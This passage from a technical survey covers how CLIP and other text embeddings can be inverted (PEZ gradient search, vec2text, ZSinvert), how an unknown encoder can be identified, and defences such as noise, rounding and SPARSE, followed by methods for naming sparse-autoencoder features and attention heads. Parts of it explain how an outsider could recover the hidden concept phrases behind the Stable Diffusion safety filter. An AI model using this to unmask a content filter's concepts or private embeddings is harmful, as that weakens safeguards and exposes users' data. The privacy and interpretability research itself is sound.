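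Even in transparent phrases, one word can outweigh the other. Nagar and colleagues combined 25 adjectives with 25 nouns and checked which word was closer to each phrase. In Mistral's model, "beige" and "watermelon" tended to dominate their phrases, while "brown" and "dog" tended to be weak. Other models had different dominant words. If CLIP behaves similarly, a search for the words nearest the vector of "beige dog" might return many words for pale colours and no animals. The outsider could then recover the noun by trying every word in the list after "beige".

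The best evidence on how CLIP handles compounds comes from tests with images. *Do Vision-Language Models Understand Compound Nouns?* (Kumar, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) introduces Compun, a benchmark of 400 common compound nouns. Each has three photographs, one of the compound and one of each component noun. Given "lab coat", for example, the model has to score the photograph of a lab coat above those of a lab and a coat. Random guessing is right 33.3% of the time.

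| Test on Compun | Correct |
|---|---|
| People | 96.25% |
| OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP | 83.90% |
| CLIP | 78.25% |
| CLIP, with the two nouns in reverse order | 41.00% |
| CLIP, choosing among all 1,200 images | 12% |

The three-way choice is easy, and the drop to 12% shows how much CLIP's success depends on having only two wrong answers. The winning images had cosines of about 0.25 with the text, which is normal for CLIP. Because of the modality gap, photographs score about the same with their own category names. Kumar and colleagues nevertheless take the low cosines as a sign of weak understanding.

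The researchers sorted the compounds by what a picture of each shows. In 199, only one of the nouns is visible and the other modifies it, as in "coffee grain". In 106, both are visible, as in "snow ball", and in 95, neither is, as in "cricket bat". By count, CLIP made the most errors on the "coffee grain" type and the fewest on the "cricket bat" type. But the "coffee grain" group is about twice as large as either of the others, so its error rate may not be much higher.

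The good results on "cricket bat" suggest that CLIP learned some compounds as separate objects from captions that name them. This helps it recognise images but makes the phrase harder to decode. If the vector for "cricket bat" lies near those for other sports equipment and away from those for animals and insects, "cricket" and "bat" may not be among its nearest words. A search would then find the phrase only if the candidate list contained the whole compound. However, Compun compares texts with images, and nobody has measured how far such compounds lie from their component words in CLIP's text space.

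### Word order and which attribute belongs to which object

Addition ignores order, so the additive model gives "lab coat" and "coat lab" the same vector. CLIP's text encoder distinguishes them, at least to some extent. Reversing the nouns in Compun lowered accuracy from 78.25% to 41.00%, close to chance. An outsider who has found two component words therefore has to try them in both orders, and the right order will have the higher cosine.

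The problem is harder when a text describes two objects. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) describes the usual test. A picture shows an orange square and a blue triangle, and the model has to choose between "an orange square and a blue triangle" and "an orange triangle and a blue square". Under a purely additive model, the two captions are identical:

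(orange + square) + (blue + triangle) = (orange + triangle) + (blue + square)

Binding means matching each attribute to the object it belongs to. Models such as CLIP often fail at this when they compare a text with an image. A model that fails in this way is called a bag of words because it treats a text as an unordered collection of words.

The text vectors themselves contain the pairing. Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, encoded captions of scenes with two objects and tried to rebuild each caption's vector from simpler parts. A sum of separate concepts, such as colours and shapes, explained 84% of the variation between the vectors, while a sum of two whole objects explained 92%. The sum of objects also identified the right scene from 160,000 in 97% of cases.

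They then subtracted the concept parts from each vector and trained a simple classifier on what was left. The classifier's accuracy at naming the separate concepts fell from 100% to 6%, but its accuracy at naming the objects stayed at 99%. The vector therefore contains something that represents "orange square" in addition to the parts for "orange" and "square".

Binding is therefore a problem when an outsider looks for component words, but not when the outsider confirms a phrase. The nearest words to "an orange square and a blue triangle" would be the same four whichever shape was orange. Encoding both versions should show which is correct, since only that one gives a cosine of 1.

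A filter, however, compares the vector with images, where the pairing is largely lost. If a company's hidden phrase were "a red car", the filter might also block an image of a blue car in front of a red house. An outsider who had recovered the exact phrase would still have to test the filter on images to find this out.

*Geometry-Aware CLIP Retrieval* shows how much can go missing when vectors are simply added.

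*Geometry-Aware CLIP Retrieval via Local Cross-Modal Alignment and Steering* (2026) reports a test on scenes with several objects. Vectors for single objects, such as "large red rubber sphere", were almost perfect at finding images with the right attributes. But when the researchers averaged the vectors of several objects into one query, the right image was among the top ten results 9.4% of the time, compared with 23.0% for the ordinary CLIP query.

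Addition also describes which parts of an image CLIP responds to. *Grad-ECLIP* (2025) draws heat maps of the regions that raise an image's score with a text. The map for a phrase such as "young horse" was most similar to the sum of the maps for "young" and "horse". This was also true of phrases that did not fit the picture, such as "white horse" for a horse of another colour.

Researchers disagree about whether any model of this type could do better. Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is CLIP ideal?* that none can. They require an image of two objects to be close to both objects' vectors and far from all others. They turn this into a maximisation problem, whose solution points along the sum of the two objects' vectors. From this, they argue that a space of unit vectors compared by cosine cannot represent basic content correctly and also handle binding, spatial relations or negation.

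Uselis and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion through experiments. They trained small CLIP-style models, which also compare vectors by cosine, from scratch on artificial scenes and tested them on objects absent from training. With 400 possible objects, the models bound attributes correctly once they had seen about half of those objects. With 2,500 or more, seeing about 30% to 40% was enough. The vectors in these models followed a rule that multiplies concept vectors together, under which, for example, orange × square differs from orange × triangle.

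The two results may be compatible. Kang and colleagues look for the vector that solves their maximisation problem, whereas a model only needs the right caption to score higher than the wrong ones, so its vectors need not be plain sums. The experiments used artificial scenes with at most two objects, so they do not show that a model trained on web captions would learn the same rule.

Uselis and colleagues trained networks to predict CLIP's vectors from a list of the concepts in a scene, then tested them on combinations the networks had not seen. The predicted vectors usually contained the right concepts, but for CLIP's image encoder they identified the right objects less than 20% of the time. The multiplication rule did no better on CLIP's vectors. No known formula predicts the vector CLIP will produce for a new combination of attributes and objects, so an outsider has to run the encoder to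 check one.

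## Recovering text without a candidate list

A word list is little help when the hidden text is a full caption, a misspelling or an invented name. CLIP's 49,152 tokens can form about 8 × 10<sup>46</sup> sequences of ten tokens, too many to list. Piecing a phrase together from the vector's nearest words also gets harder as the phrase gets longer, because each word in it stands out less.

Embedding inversion does without the list. It takes the hidden vector h as a target and constructs a text x′ for which

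cos(E(x′), h)

is as high as possible, where E is the text encoder. A program can do this by following the encoder's own gradients, or by training a second network to turn vectors back into text.

### Gradient search over tokens

A program can calculate how a small change to each number in the token vectors would affect the cosine with the hidden vector. These rates of change form the gradient, and moving the token vectors along it raises the cosine. But a text can contain only real tokens, and a point halfway between the vectors for "boat" and "ship" does not correspond to a token.

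Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, introduced a method called PEZ that handles this by keeping two versions of the text. The soft version may contain any vectors. The hard version replaces each of them with the nearest row of the token table. PEZ calculates the gradient at the hard version but applies it to the soft one. *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024) describes the steps and runs 3,000 of them on CLIP:

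```
soft = the vectors of n random tokens

repeat 3,000 times:
    hard = for each row of soft, the nearest row of the token table
    score = cosine(encode(hard), h)
    if score is the highest so far: best = hard
    G = gradient of the score at hard
    soft = soft + step size × G

print the tokens of best
```

Suppose the token vector for "boat" is (1, 0), the one for "ship" is (0, 1), and the soft vector starts at (0.9, 0.1). The nearest token is "boat". If the gradient at "boat" moves the soft vector by (−0.15, 0.15) each step, the soft vector goes to (0.75, 0.25), (0.6, 0.4), and then (0.45, 0.55), where the nearest token changes to "ship". A program that restarted from (1, 0) after every step would return to "boat" each time and never reach "ship".

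The search needs the encoder's weights to calculate the gradient. Wen and colleagues used it on image vectors to find prompts that make an image generator produce similar pictures. An image has no original text to recover, but when the hidden vector is a stored text encoding, the correct text exists and would score exactly 1.

### What the search recovers from CLIP

In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) tested PEZ on the text vectors of 100 random MS-COCO captions. They used three sizes of CLIP, each in its standard form and in a robust form they had trained to tolerate typing errors.

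The robust training starts from the standard encoder. For each of 80,000 captions, the program looks for the one-character change that moves the caption's vector farthest. It then adjusts the encoder so that the altered caption gets nearly the same vector that the standard encoder gave the original. The standard encoder is very sensitive to such changes. In a test with ViT-L/14 on MS-COCO captions, one badly chosen character lowered the average cosine between a caption and its altered copy to 0.56 with the standard encoder and 0.87 with the robust one.

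Word recall is the share of the original words that appear anywhere in the reconstruction. BLEU, which ranges from 0 to 100, also depends on word order because it counts the short runs of words that the two texts share.

| Encoder | Cosine | Word recall | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14, standard | 0.89 | 34.4% | 8.3 |
| ViT-L/14, robust | 0.95 | 46.4% | 12.2 |
| ViT-H/14, standard | 0.86 | 33.5% | 8.9 |
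| ViT-H/14, robust | 0.93 | 49.0% | 13.7 |
| ViT-g/14, standard | 0.94 | 43.7% | 5.6 |
| ViT-g/14, robust | 0.96 | 54.8% | 12.2 |

With standard ViT-L/14, the encoder behind the Stable Diffusion filter, the recovered text had a cosine of 0.89 but contained only about a third of the correct words. With standard ViT-g/14, the cosine reached 0.94, but more than half of the words were still missing. The filter's near matches, at 0.93 to 0.95, were each only about one word away from the right phrase. A cosine in this range is therefore weaker evidence of a match for a whole caption than for a two-word phrase.

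The true caption would have scored 1 in every case, so the search stopped short of the best answer. Poor recovery therefore reflects a weak search at least as much as missing information in the vector. Word recall also understates how much meaning was recovered. For a caption about a cat in between two cars in a parking lot, standard ViT-H/14 gave "seemingly domestic cat sits standing among two cars in parking", and word recall counts "among" as a failure to find "between".

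Other reconstructions are misleading. With standard ViT-g/14, "A clean kitchen with the windows white and open" became "view of a white kitchen and nicely clean windows". Nearly all the important words are there, but "clean" and "white" have swapped nouns. The only sign of the error in the result is a cosine below 1.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues suggest that word order is lost because CLIP behaves like a bag of words. That may be only part of the explanation, since CLIP's text vectors encode which adjective belongs to which noun. A search that adjusts each token separately may also never swap two words if changing either one alone lowers the score. An outsider could test this by removing the nonsense tokens and encoding the remaining words in different orders. Eight words have 40,320 orders, which take about four minutes at 10,000 texts a minute.

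The robust encoders did better on every measure, probably because their scores change more smoothly as the text changes. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports a similar effect for images. When a program adjusted random images to match a text, standard CLIP mostly produced noise, while robust versions produced recognisable features of the text's subject. Standard CLIP can therefore give a high score to an input that means nothing to a person.

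The robust encoders' higher cosines are weaker evidence than their higher word recall. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained versions with stronger attacks and no ban on creating new words, the vectors of different category names moved closer together, which would also raise the cosine of a wrong text.

An outsider cannot choose which encoder made the hidden vector. But because the robust encoder learned to stay close to the standard one, an outsider might guide the search with the robust encoder and check the result with the standard one. This combination is untested, since Abad Rocamora and colleagues inverted each encoder's vectors only with that same encoder. A developer who adopts a robust encoder to handle misspelled prompts also makes stored phrases easier to recover.

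### Training a decoder to draft and correct

Gradient search produces garbled text because nothing in it favours normal sentences. Vec2text, which John Morris and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a language model to write the text instead. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (Seputis, Li and colleagues, 2025) and *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) both describe how Vec2text works.

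The attacker first encodes a large collection of texts, then trains a network called the inverter on the resulting pairs of texts and vectors. The inverter converts a vector into 16 made-up token vectors, which a small language model, T5-base, uses to generate a first draft of the text.

A second network, the corrector, improves the draft. The program encodes the draft to get its vector ĥ and gives the corrector

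[M₁(h), M₂(ĥ), M₃(h − ĥ), w₁, …, w<sub>n</sub>]

where w₁ to w<sub>n</sub> are the token vectors of the draft, and M₁, M₂ and M₃ are small networks that turn each vector into a form the language model can read. The difference h − ĥ shows in which direction the draft is wrong. The corrector writes a new draft, the program encodes that one, and the cycle repeats. The program can also carry several drafts forward at each round and keep the best, which is called beam search.

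Vec2text only needs to run the encoder on selected texts. It doesn't use the encoder's gradients, so it also works on commercial encoders accessed through an API.

Seputis and colleagues repeated the original experiments with the published inversion models. These are their results for GTR-base, a text-only encoder with 768-number vectors, on passages cut to 32 tokens:

| Stage | Cosine | BLEU | Exact matches |
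|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 0.91 | 31.4 | 0% |
| 1 correction | 0.94 | 49.4 | 1.0% |
| 20 corrections | 0.98 | 83.6 | 58.2% |
| 50 corrections | 0.99 | 84.6 | 59.1% |
| 50 corrections with beam search | 0.99 | 98.5 | 94.0% |

The original paper reported 92.0% exact matches for the last row. Here too, a cosine of 0.91 or 0.94 went with almost no exact matches, and the last two rows have the same rounded cosine although one recovered far more texts. The reproduction confirms that the published models work as described, but it did not test whether retraining them would give the same result.

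Recovery depends heavily on text length. An inversion model for OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, trained on texts of up to 128 tokens, recovered 8.1% of passages exactly at 81 tokens but only 4.8% at 32 tokens. The original paper reported 60.9% at 32 tokens, apparently with a separate, unreleased model. On other kinds of text, BLEU ranged from 95.1 for short Quora questions to 7.9 for news articles cut to 128 tokens.

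The same model recovered some strings that no ordinary word list would contain. From a leaked collection of passwords, it reconstructed 36% of the easy ones (such as "josue12"), 22% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones. The model for GTR-base recovered none of them.

### Commercial encoders and CLIP

Elaasar and Lopes trained vec2text on two commercial encoders and GTR-base, using 8.8 million web passages. They then tried to recover 800 texts of 60 to 80 characters in each of five categories. The table gives the percentage of exact matches, ignoring capital letters.

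| Text | GTR-base | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Mistral mistral-embed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8 | 47.4 | 31.6 |
| General instructions | 11.1 | 24.5 | 18.5 |
| The same instructions, reworded | 8.1 | 19.8 | 12.6 |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0 | 14.4 | 9.9 |
| Short code snippets | 6.0 | 9.8 | 7.0 |

The health-related instructions were selected by filtering for words such as "disease" and "doctor". Many probably follow set patterns like "What are the symptoms of…", which a language model can complete from very little information. Elaasar and Lopes did not run the attack with shuffled vectors, so nobody knows how many of the matches came from the decoder's knowledge of common phrases.

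Elaasar and Lopes recovered at most 14.8% of these texts from GTR-base, but the reproduction recovered 94.0% of its passages. Elaasar and Lopes allowed five corrections without beam search, the reproduction allowed 50 with beam search, and the two studies tested different kinds of text. A low recovery rate may only reflect a limited attack, so it doesn't show that an encoder is safe.

All these decoder results come from text-only encoders, but much of the method should carry over to CLIP. ViT-L/14's vectors have the same number of dimensions as GTR-base's, and an outsider with CLIP's weights can make as many training pairs as needed. At 10,000 texts a minute, one GPU could encode 8.8 million captions in about 15 hours.

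The recovery rates may not carry over to CLIP. Training CLIP to match captions with pictures did little to make it preserve details that no photograph shows, so a decoder might struggle to recover them. Because length matters so much, a decoder trained on web passages would also be a poor choice for phrases like "explicit content", and the outsider would do better to train on captions and short phrases. The outsider can still check the decoder's output by encoding it and looking for a cosine of 1 with the hidden vector.

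### When the outsider lacks the encoder

Sometimes the outsider has a vector but doesn't know which encoder made it. *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) shows how to identify the encoder inside a document search system, even when the system reveals no vectors. The attacker sends a query, notes which documents come back, and runs the same query through each candidate encoder on a copy of the documents. The attacker then compares the results with the Jaccard index, the number of documents in both sets divided by the number in either. If the system returns documents 1, 2 and 3 and a candidate returns 2, 3 and 4, the index is 2/4 = 0.5, which rules the candidate out, as would any value below 1.

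With 13 candidate encoders and three documents per query, each of 1,249 of the 7,433 automatically written questions could identify the right encoder on its own. Strings of random letters worked too. The test covered only text encoders, and the right one was always among the candidates. An image search engine built on CLIP might be open to the same attack, since different encoders would rank its pictures differently.

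Raelijohn and colleagues also compare what the various inversion methods require. The table adds gradient search.

| Method | Access to the encoder | What else the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | Its weights | Nothing |
| Vec2text | Can run it on chosen texts | A large set of text-vector pairs for training |
| ZSinvert | Can run it on chosen texts | A general language model |
| Zero2Text | Can run it on chosen texts | A general language model |
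| ALGEN | Can run it on chosen texts | A few leaked vectors and a decoder for another encoder |
| TEIA | None | A small leaked set of text-vector pairs |

ZSinvert, described in *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025), avoids training a new decoder for each encoder. A language model proposes next words, and the program keeps the partial texts whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to the target. Further rounds refine the best text. The result may be worded differently from the original despite a high cosine similarity, because different sentences can have very similar meanings. A final model, trained in advance, therefore predicts the original text from several attempts.

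ALGEN fits a matrix that converts vectors from the unfamiliar space into the space of an encoder the attacker controls. A decoder trained on that encoder's vectors then generates the text. TEIA trains a substitute that imitates the unavailable encoder and attacks the substitute, but it recovers little of the text. On one set of sentences encoded with an OpenAI model, TEIA scored 0.22 on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap in words and order and equals 1 for identical texts. An older decoder method scored 0.14.

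None of these methods works from one vector alone, because without the vector's encoder or any known pairs there is nothing to compare it with.

### Defences and what they cost

The commonest defence adds a small random number to every entry of the vector:

stored vector = h + λε

where each entry of ε comes from a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and λ sets the strength. Seputis and colleagues found that λ = 0.01 gave the best balance on five document collections, since it defeated vec2text while searches still worked. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) also reports that noise of this size barely affects ordinary uses, but proposes a method for inverting vectors protected in this way. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) is less optimistic about the defence, because only very small amounts of noise leave a search system usable.

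For a vector of length 1 with 768 entries, the noise has a length of about λ√768, so the cosine between the stored and original vectors is about 1/√(1 + 768λ²). This is 0.9996 for λ = 0.001, 0.96 for λ = 0.01 and 0.34 for λ = 0.1.

At λ = 0.01, a search through a candidate list would probably lose only the ability to prove an exact match. A decoder is affected more because it relies on small differences between the target and its own draft.

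The same noise would lower every score in the Stable Diffusion filter by about 4%, which the developers could offset by lowering the thresholds. It would also randomly shift each image's score up or down, typically by about 0.01. That is as large as the adjustment the filter makes for its special care concepts, so some borderline images would be classified differently.

The right amount of noise also depends on the size of the vector's entries. *DeepInvert* (2026) compares two language models whose internal vectors received the same noise, with an average size of 0.056. The average entry was 6.5 times as large as the noise in LLaMA3-8B but only 1.5 times as large in Qwen3.5-27B, where the attack did worse.

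Rounding is simpler because it needs no tuning. Seputis and colleagues stored each entry as one of about 255 integers and converted it back before use. On a collection of debate arguments, vec2text's BLEU fell from 59.1 to 19.0 while search quality stayed at 0.281. On Quora questions, BLEU fell only from 35.9 to 27.3.

Rounding would have almost no effect on a search through a candidate list. If the largest entry of a 768-number vector is 0.2, the rounded vector still has a cosine of about 0.9999 with the original. An error that small can't remove much information, so the decoder probably failed because it had never seen rounded vectors in training. As Seputis and colleagues point out, an attacker who knows about the rounding could train a decoder on rounded vectors.

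*Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* mentions another defence, which multiplies all the vectors by a secret number. This can't stop an outsider who uses cosine similarity, because cosine similarity ignores a vector's length.

Tsai, Hsiao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks*, try to hide only what the user considers sensitive, such as names or illnesses. Their method, SPARSE, copies sentences that contain sensitive words and removes those words from the copies. It then learns which few entries of the vector best distinguish the originals from the copies, and adds more noise to those entries than to the others. The number ε (unrelated to the noise vector above) sets the overall amount of noise, with smaller values giving more.

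Leakage is the share of sensitive words that vec2text predicted correctly, and usefulness is how well the vectors still matched people's ratings of sentence similarity. Both are percentages, measured with the GTR-base encoder.

| Protection | Leakage | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.1 | 74.3 |
| Uniform noise, ε = 20 | 38.2 | 72.5 |
| SPARSE, ε = 20 | 37.0 | 73.3 |
| Uniform noise, ε = 10 | 22.3 | 60.7 |
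| SPARSE, ε = 10 | 19.3 | 65.3 |
| Uniform noise, ε = 5 | 7.4 | 29.3 |
| SPARSE, ε = 5 | 4.3 | 34.1 |

SPARSE beat uniform noise at every level, but most of the protection came from the amount of noise. Cutting leakage below 5% reduced usefulness by more than half. The advantage was larger in some categories of clinical notes, where, at ε = 10, SPARSE reduced correct guesses of a patient's sex from 88% to 28%, while uniform noise reduced them to 43%.

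Protecting one concept also reduces leakage of related ones. When Tsai and colleagues protected individual weekday names, leakage fell by 76% for the protected name, by 46% for similar words and by 12% for unrelated words.

Simpler attacks withstood the noise better. At ε = 5, SPARSE cut leakage by 93% against vec2text but by 67% against a small network that predicts only which words are present. The network's task resembles a search for component words, so such a search may still succeed under noise that stops a decoder.

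Concept-specific noise suits a document whose vector contains one sensitive detail among many harmless ones. It would not suit an image filter, whose vector is used only to detect the hidden concept.

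## Naming learned directions by their nearest words

A learned direction does not come from encoding a phrase, so an outsider cannot confirm its name by finding a phrase whose embedding has a cosine of 1 with it. They can only judge the name by which images activate the direction and what changes when someone strengthens or removes it.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

The vector of a photograph mixes everything in the picture. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to take such vectors apart. It turns a vector a into a much longer list of strengths f, most of them 0, and rebuilds the vector from that list:

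f = ReLU(Wa)

â = Σ<sub>c</sub> f<sub>c</sub> p<sub>c</sub>

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Researchers call each position c in the list a feature, and p<sub>c</sub> is the feature's direction, a vector as long as a. Training adjusts the matrix W and all the directions to minimise

loss = ‖â − a‖² + λ Σ<sub>c</sub> f<sub>c</sub>

The second term penalizes the total strength, as in SpLiCE, which writes a vector as a sum of words. A larger λ leaves fewer features active.

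SpLiCE starts from a fixed list of words, so its directions have names from the beginning. An autoencoder can find directions that no word list contains, but someone has to name them afterward.

In *Discover-then-Name*, researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics trained an autoencoder with 8,192 features on image vectors of 1,024 numbers from the ResNet-50 version of CLIP. The pictures came from CC3M, a collection of about three million captioned web images, but the training did not use the captions.

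### The naming rule

The researchers encoded the 20,000 most frequent English words with CLIP's text encoder T and gave each feature the word closest to its direction:

name of c = the word v with the highest cos(p<sub>c</sub>, T(v))

The printed formula uses "arg min", which would choose the least similar word. This is an error, since the rest of the paper describes a search for the highest cosine similarity.

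The rule makes sense because p<sub>c</sub> is what the autoencoder would output if only feature c were active, with a strength of 1. If the feature stands for smiling, p<sub>c</sub> should resemble the vector of a picture that shows only smiling, and CLIP's training puts pictures near their captions.

Many of the names fit well. The pictures that most strongly activated the feature named "asleep" showed sleeping animals of different species and came from four image collections the autoencoder had not seen. But the researchers chose such examples from features whose directions were close to their words, so these examples are the best cases.

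### How well the names fit

For a fairer sample, the researchers sorted the 8,192 features by the cosine between each feature's direction and its name, then drew five features at random from each of the top 2,000, the middle 4,192 and the bottom 2,000. For each feature, 22 people saw the name and the 12 pictures that activated the feature most strongly, and rated from 1 to 5 whether the pictures shared a concept and whether the name described it. The survey also included nine of CLIP's own units, named by an earlier method from the same word list.

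The autoencoder's features scored clearly higher than CLIP's own units on both questions. Consistency and name accuracy both fell as the cosine fell. Some features in the bottom group had no recognisable concept, but the rule still assigned them a word. Other features were consistent but had the wrong name. The study used only 15 features and an internal survey, so it shows the trend but does not establish what share of the 8,192 names are right.

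A second test used SUN Attributes, a set of scene photographs that people labelled with 102 attributes. The researchers used the attributes as the word list, dropped features that were far from every attribute, and merged features with the same name. They then compared the active attributes for each photograph with the human labels using the Jaccard index, which measures the overlap between two sets.

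| Method | Jaccard index (%) |
|---|---|
| Comparing the photograph directly with each attribute word in CLIP | 22.0 |
| Named autoencoder features | 18.3 |
| An earlier concept method in a similar test | 15.7 |

If the two sets were always the same size, an index of 18.3 would mean that about 31% of the attributes matched, and 22.0 would mean about 36%. Both figures are low, so much of the error comes from CLIP or from the labels. Comparing the two figures is more useful for judging names. A feature named after an attribute tracked that attribute somewhat less well than the word's own text vector did, so the name is only approximate.

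### Words that are not on the list

The rule can only return words from the list. The researchers found two features both named "bridge", one for arch bridges and one for suspension bridges. When they added "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" to the list, each feature received the correct name. When they instead removed "bridge", the names became "prague" and "lisbon", cities with a famous arch bridge and a famous suspension bridge, respectively. Two features named "tree" were renamed "christmas tree" and "tree in field" with a longer list, and "ornaments" and "branches" with a shorter one.

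An outsider who saw only "prague" would probably conclude that the feature stood for a place, and couldn't tell from the word alone that a better one was missing. The cosine might reveal this, since it must have been lower for "prague" than for "bridge", but only if the outsider knows what a good score looks like.

Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, set a minimum score. They trained several kinds of autoencoder on 768-number image vectors from ViT-L/14. One kind uses the penalty described above, and another, TopK, keeps only the k strongest features for each image. Their design, Matryoshka, rebuilds each vector from its 64 strongest features, then from 128, 256 and so on, and is trained to reduce the sum of the errors. This encourages the strongest features to capture broad concepts and the weaker ones to add detail.

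A name was accepted only if its cosine similarity with the direction was above 0.42, the best match scored at least twice as high as the runner-up, and no other word fitted the same feature better. The table shows how many names passed all three tests.

| Autoencoder | 6,144 features | 12,288 features | 24,576 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty, λ = 0.03 | 97 | 31 | 16 |
| Penalty, λ = 0.001 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
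| TopK, k = 64 | 238 | 232 | 238 |
| TopK, k = 256 | 134 | 126 | 127 |
| Matryoshka, weighted towards few features | 140 | 132 | 121 |

The best of these autoencoders had valid names for fewer than 4% of its 6,144 features, and adding features did not produce more names. Autoencoders that used fewer features per picture generally got more names. The counts understate how many features are meaningful, because the tests are strict and the list contains only single words. The list also includes many near-duplicates, such as "blue", "blau" and "bleu", and many words with no visual meaning, so Zaigrajew and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from the low counts.

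The threshold of 0.42 also depends on whether the autoencoder's learned offset is subtracted from the word vectors. The autoencoder subtracts this offset from each vector before decomposing it. When the researchers subtracted it from the word vectors too, the highest cosines were only about 0.15 to 0.2, little more than the 0.15 that the best of 6,144 random directions would reach. When they did not, correct names scored above 0.42, and the feature for "smile" scored 0.59. Over 95% of the words kept the same best feature either way, but a reported cosine is hard to interpret without knowing whether the offset was subtracted.

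*VASAE* (2026) describes an autoencoder trained to keep its directions close to the token vectors of a model's vocabulary, so that a nearby token can name each direction. Each name comes with the cosine between the direction and the token, and a low cosine means that the name has little support.

### A case where the labels did not match

One researcher reported informally in 2024 that naming by nearest label "did not work at all". The researcher had trained an autoencoder on vectors from a late layer of CLIP's ViT-Large image encoder, using ImageNet photographs. Many features seemed clear from their pictures, including ones for Italy, rain, taxidermy and animals eating other animals. To name them, the researcher mapped each feature's direction into the shared space, compared it with "A photo of a …" for all 1,000 ImageNet category names, and turned the cosines into probabilities. The labels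 with the highest probabilities did not describe the features. This is weak evidence against the method, because the researcher spent less than a day on it and gave no figures, but the failure has several plausible explanations.

The most obvious limit is the candidate list. ImageNet's labels are kinds of object, including 118 kinds of dog, and none means Italy, rain or taxidermy. The best label for a feature that represents one of these would be wrong in the same way as "prague".

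Most of the features may also have been meaningless, which would make any name for them arbitrary. The researcher noted that the vast majority fell into a cluster of features that fired rarely and at random and pointed in nearly the same direction.

The layer a direction comes from also matters. *Discover-then-Name* applied its autoencoder to the encoder's final output, which already lies in the shared space. A direction from an earlier layer normally passes through further layers, and mapping it straight to the shared space skips any changes those layers would make.

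Converting the cosines to probabilities could have hidden a correct answer. The report doesn't mention a temperature, and without one, a label whose cosine is 0.1 higher than that of the other 999 gets a probability of 0.11% instead of 0.10%, which looks like no preference. The labels would still have been in the right order.

An autoencoder may not learn a direction for each category. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) compares the directions of three standard autoencoders with the average CLIP vector of each ImageNet category. None of the averages had a matching direction. The paper attributes this to a problem that also appeared in its tests on artificial data. Fixing 30 directions in advance raised the recovery rate to about 24%.

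Finally, the directions may respond only to images, like some of those that Dhimoïla and colleagues found, and so need not be close to any word. Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders*, note that most features of ordinary autoencoders trained on CLIP respond only to images or only to text, and call this a "split dictionary". They prove that, under certain assumptions, whenever a split dictionary exists, so does one with better agreement between images and text. The split therefore comes at least partly from how autoencoders are trained.

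Their remedy is to train on pairs of a picture and its caption and to add a term to the loss:

Σ<sub>i</sub> √(z<sub>i</sub>² + w<sub>i</sub>²)

where z<sub>i</sub> and w<sub>i</sub> are the strengths of feature i for the picture and the caption. If the picture uses only feature 1 and the caption only feature 2, both with a strength of 1, the term is 2. If both use feature 1, it is √2, or about 1.41. The autoencoder therefore does better when a picture and its caption share features, and this produced more features that respond to both.

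### Naming attention heads

Before researchers named autoencoder features, they named larger parts of CLIP's image encoder. The encoder is a transformer whose layers each contain several attention heads, which move information between patches of the image. The encoder's output is a sum of contributions from all the layers, including one from each head, so a head's contribution lies in the same space as the output and can be compared with texts.

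*Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (2023) introduced a method called TextSpan for this. Madasu, Lal and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models*, describe its steps:

```
C = the head's contribution to each of many images
R = vectors of the candidate descriptions

repeat until there are enough descriptions:
    for each description in R:
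        score = how much its dot product with C varies
                from image to image
    keep the description with the highest score
    remove its direction from C and from R
```

TextSpan scores a word by the variance of a head's contributions along that word's vector, not by cosine similarity, so it can choose a different word than a nearest-word search would. Suppose a head contributes (2, 1) to one image and (−2, 1) to another, and the vectors for "red" and "dog" are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The average contribution is (0, 1), so a search for its nearest word would return "dog". But the head adds the same amount of "dog" to both images and distinguishes them only by "red", which is what TextSpan returns. TextSpan removes the chosen direction after each round, which stops the list from filling up with synonyms.

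In the original experiments, the list for one head included "Image with a pair of subjects", "Image with five subjects" and "Image with a trio of friends", which suggests that the head responds to number. Other entries, such as "Serendipitous discovery", are harder to explain. The researchers also retrieved the pictures whose head contributions best matched the top descriptions, and in most cases the pictures showed the described attribute.

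Madasu and colleagues tested how often a head's descriptions agree with each other. They applied TextSpan to the last four layers of six CLIP models and had ChatGPT label each head, for example as "colors" or "locations", based on its descriptions. They then checked by hand whether at least three descriptions fitted the label. This was true of 56% of heads in the best model, a ViT-L/14 trained on LAION data, 45% in OpenAI's ViT-L/14, and only 14.5% in the worst model, so for many heads a single label covers a mixture of descriptions.

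### Naming directions in the weights

A head that handles colour in general may contain separate directions for red and green. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, look for these in the head's weights, without running any images. Each head has a matrix that determines what information it moves, and any matrix can be written as

M = Σ<sub>i</sub> σ<sub>i</sub> u<sub>i</sub> v<sub>i</sub><sup>T</sup>

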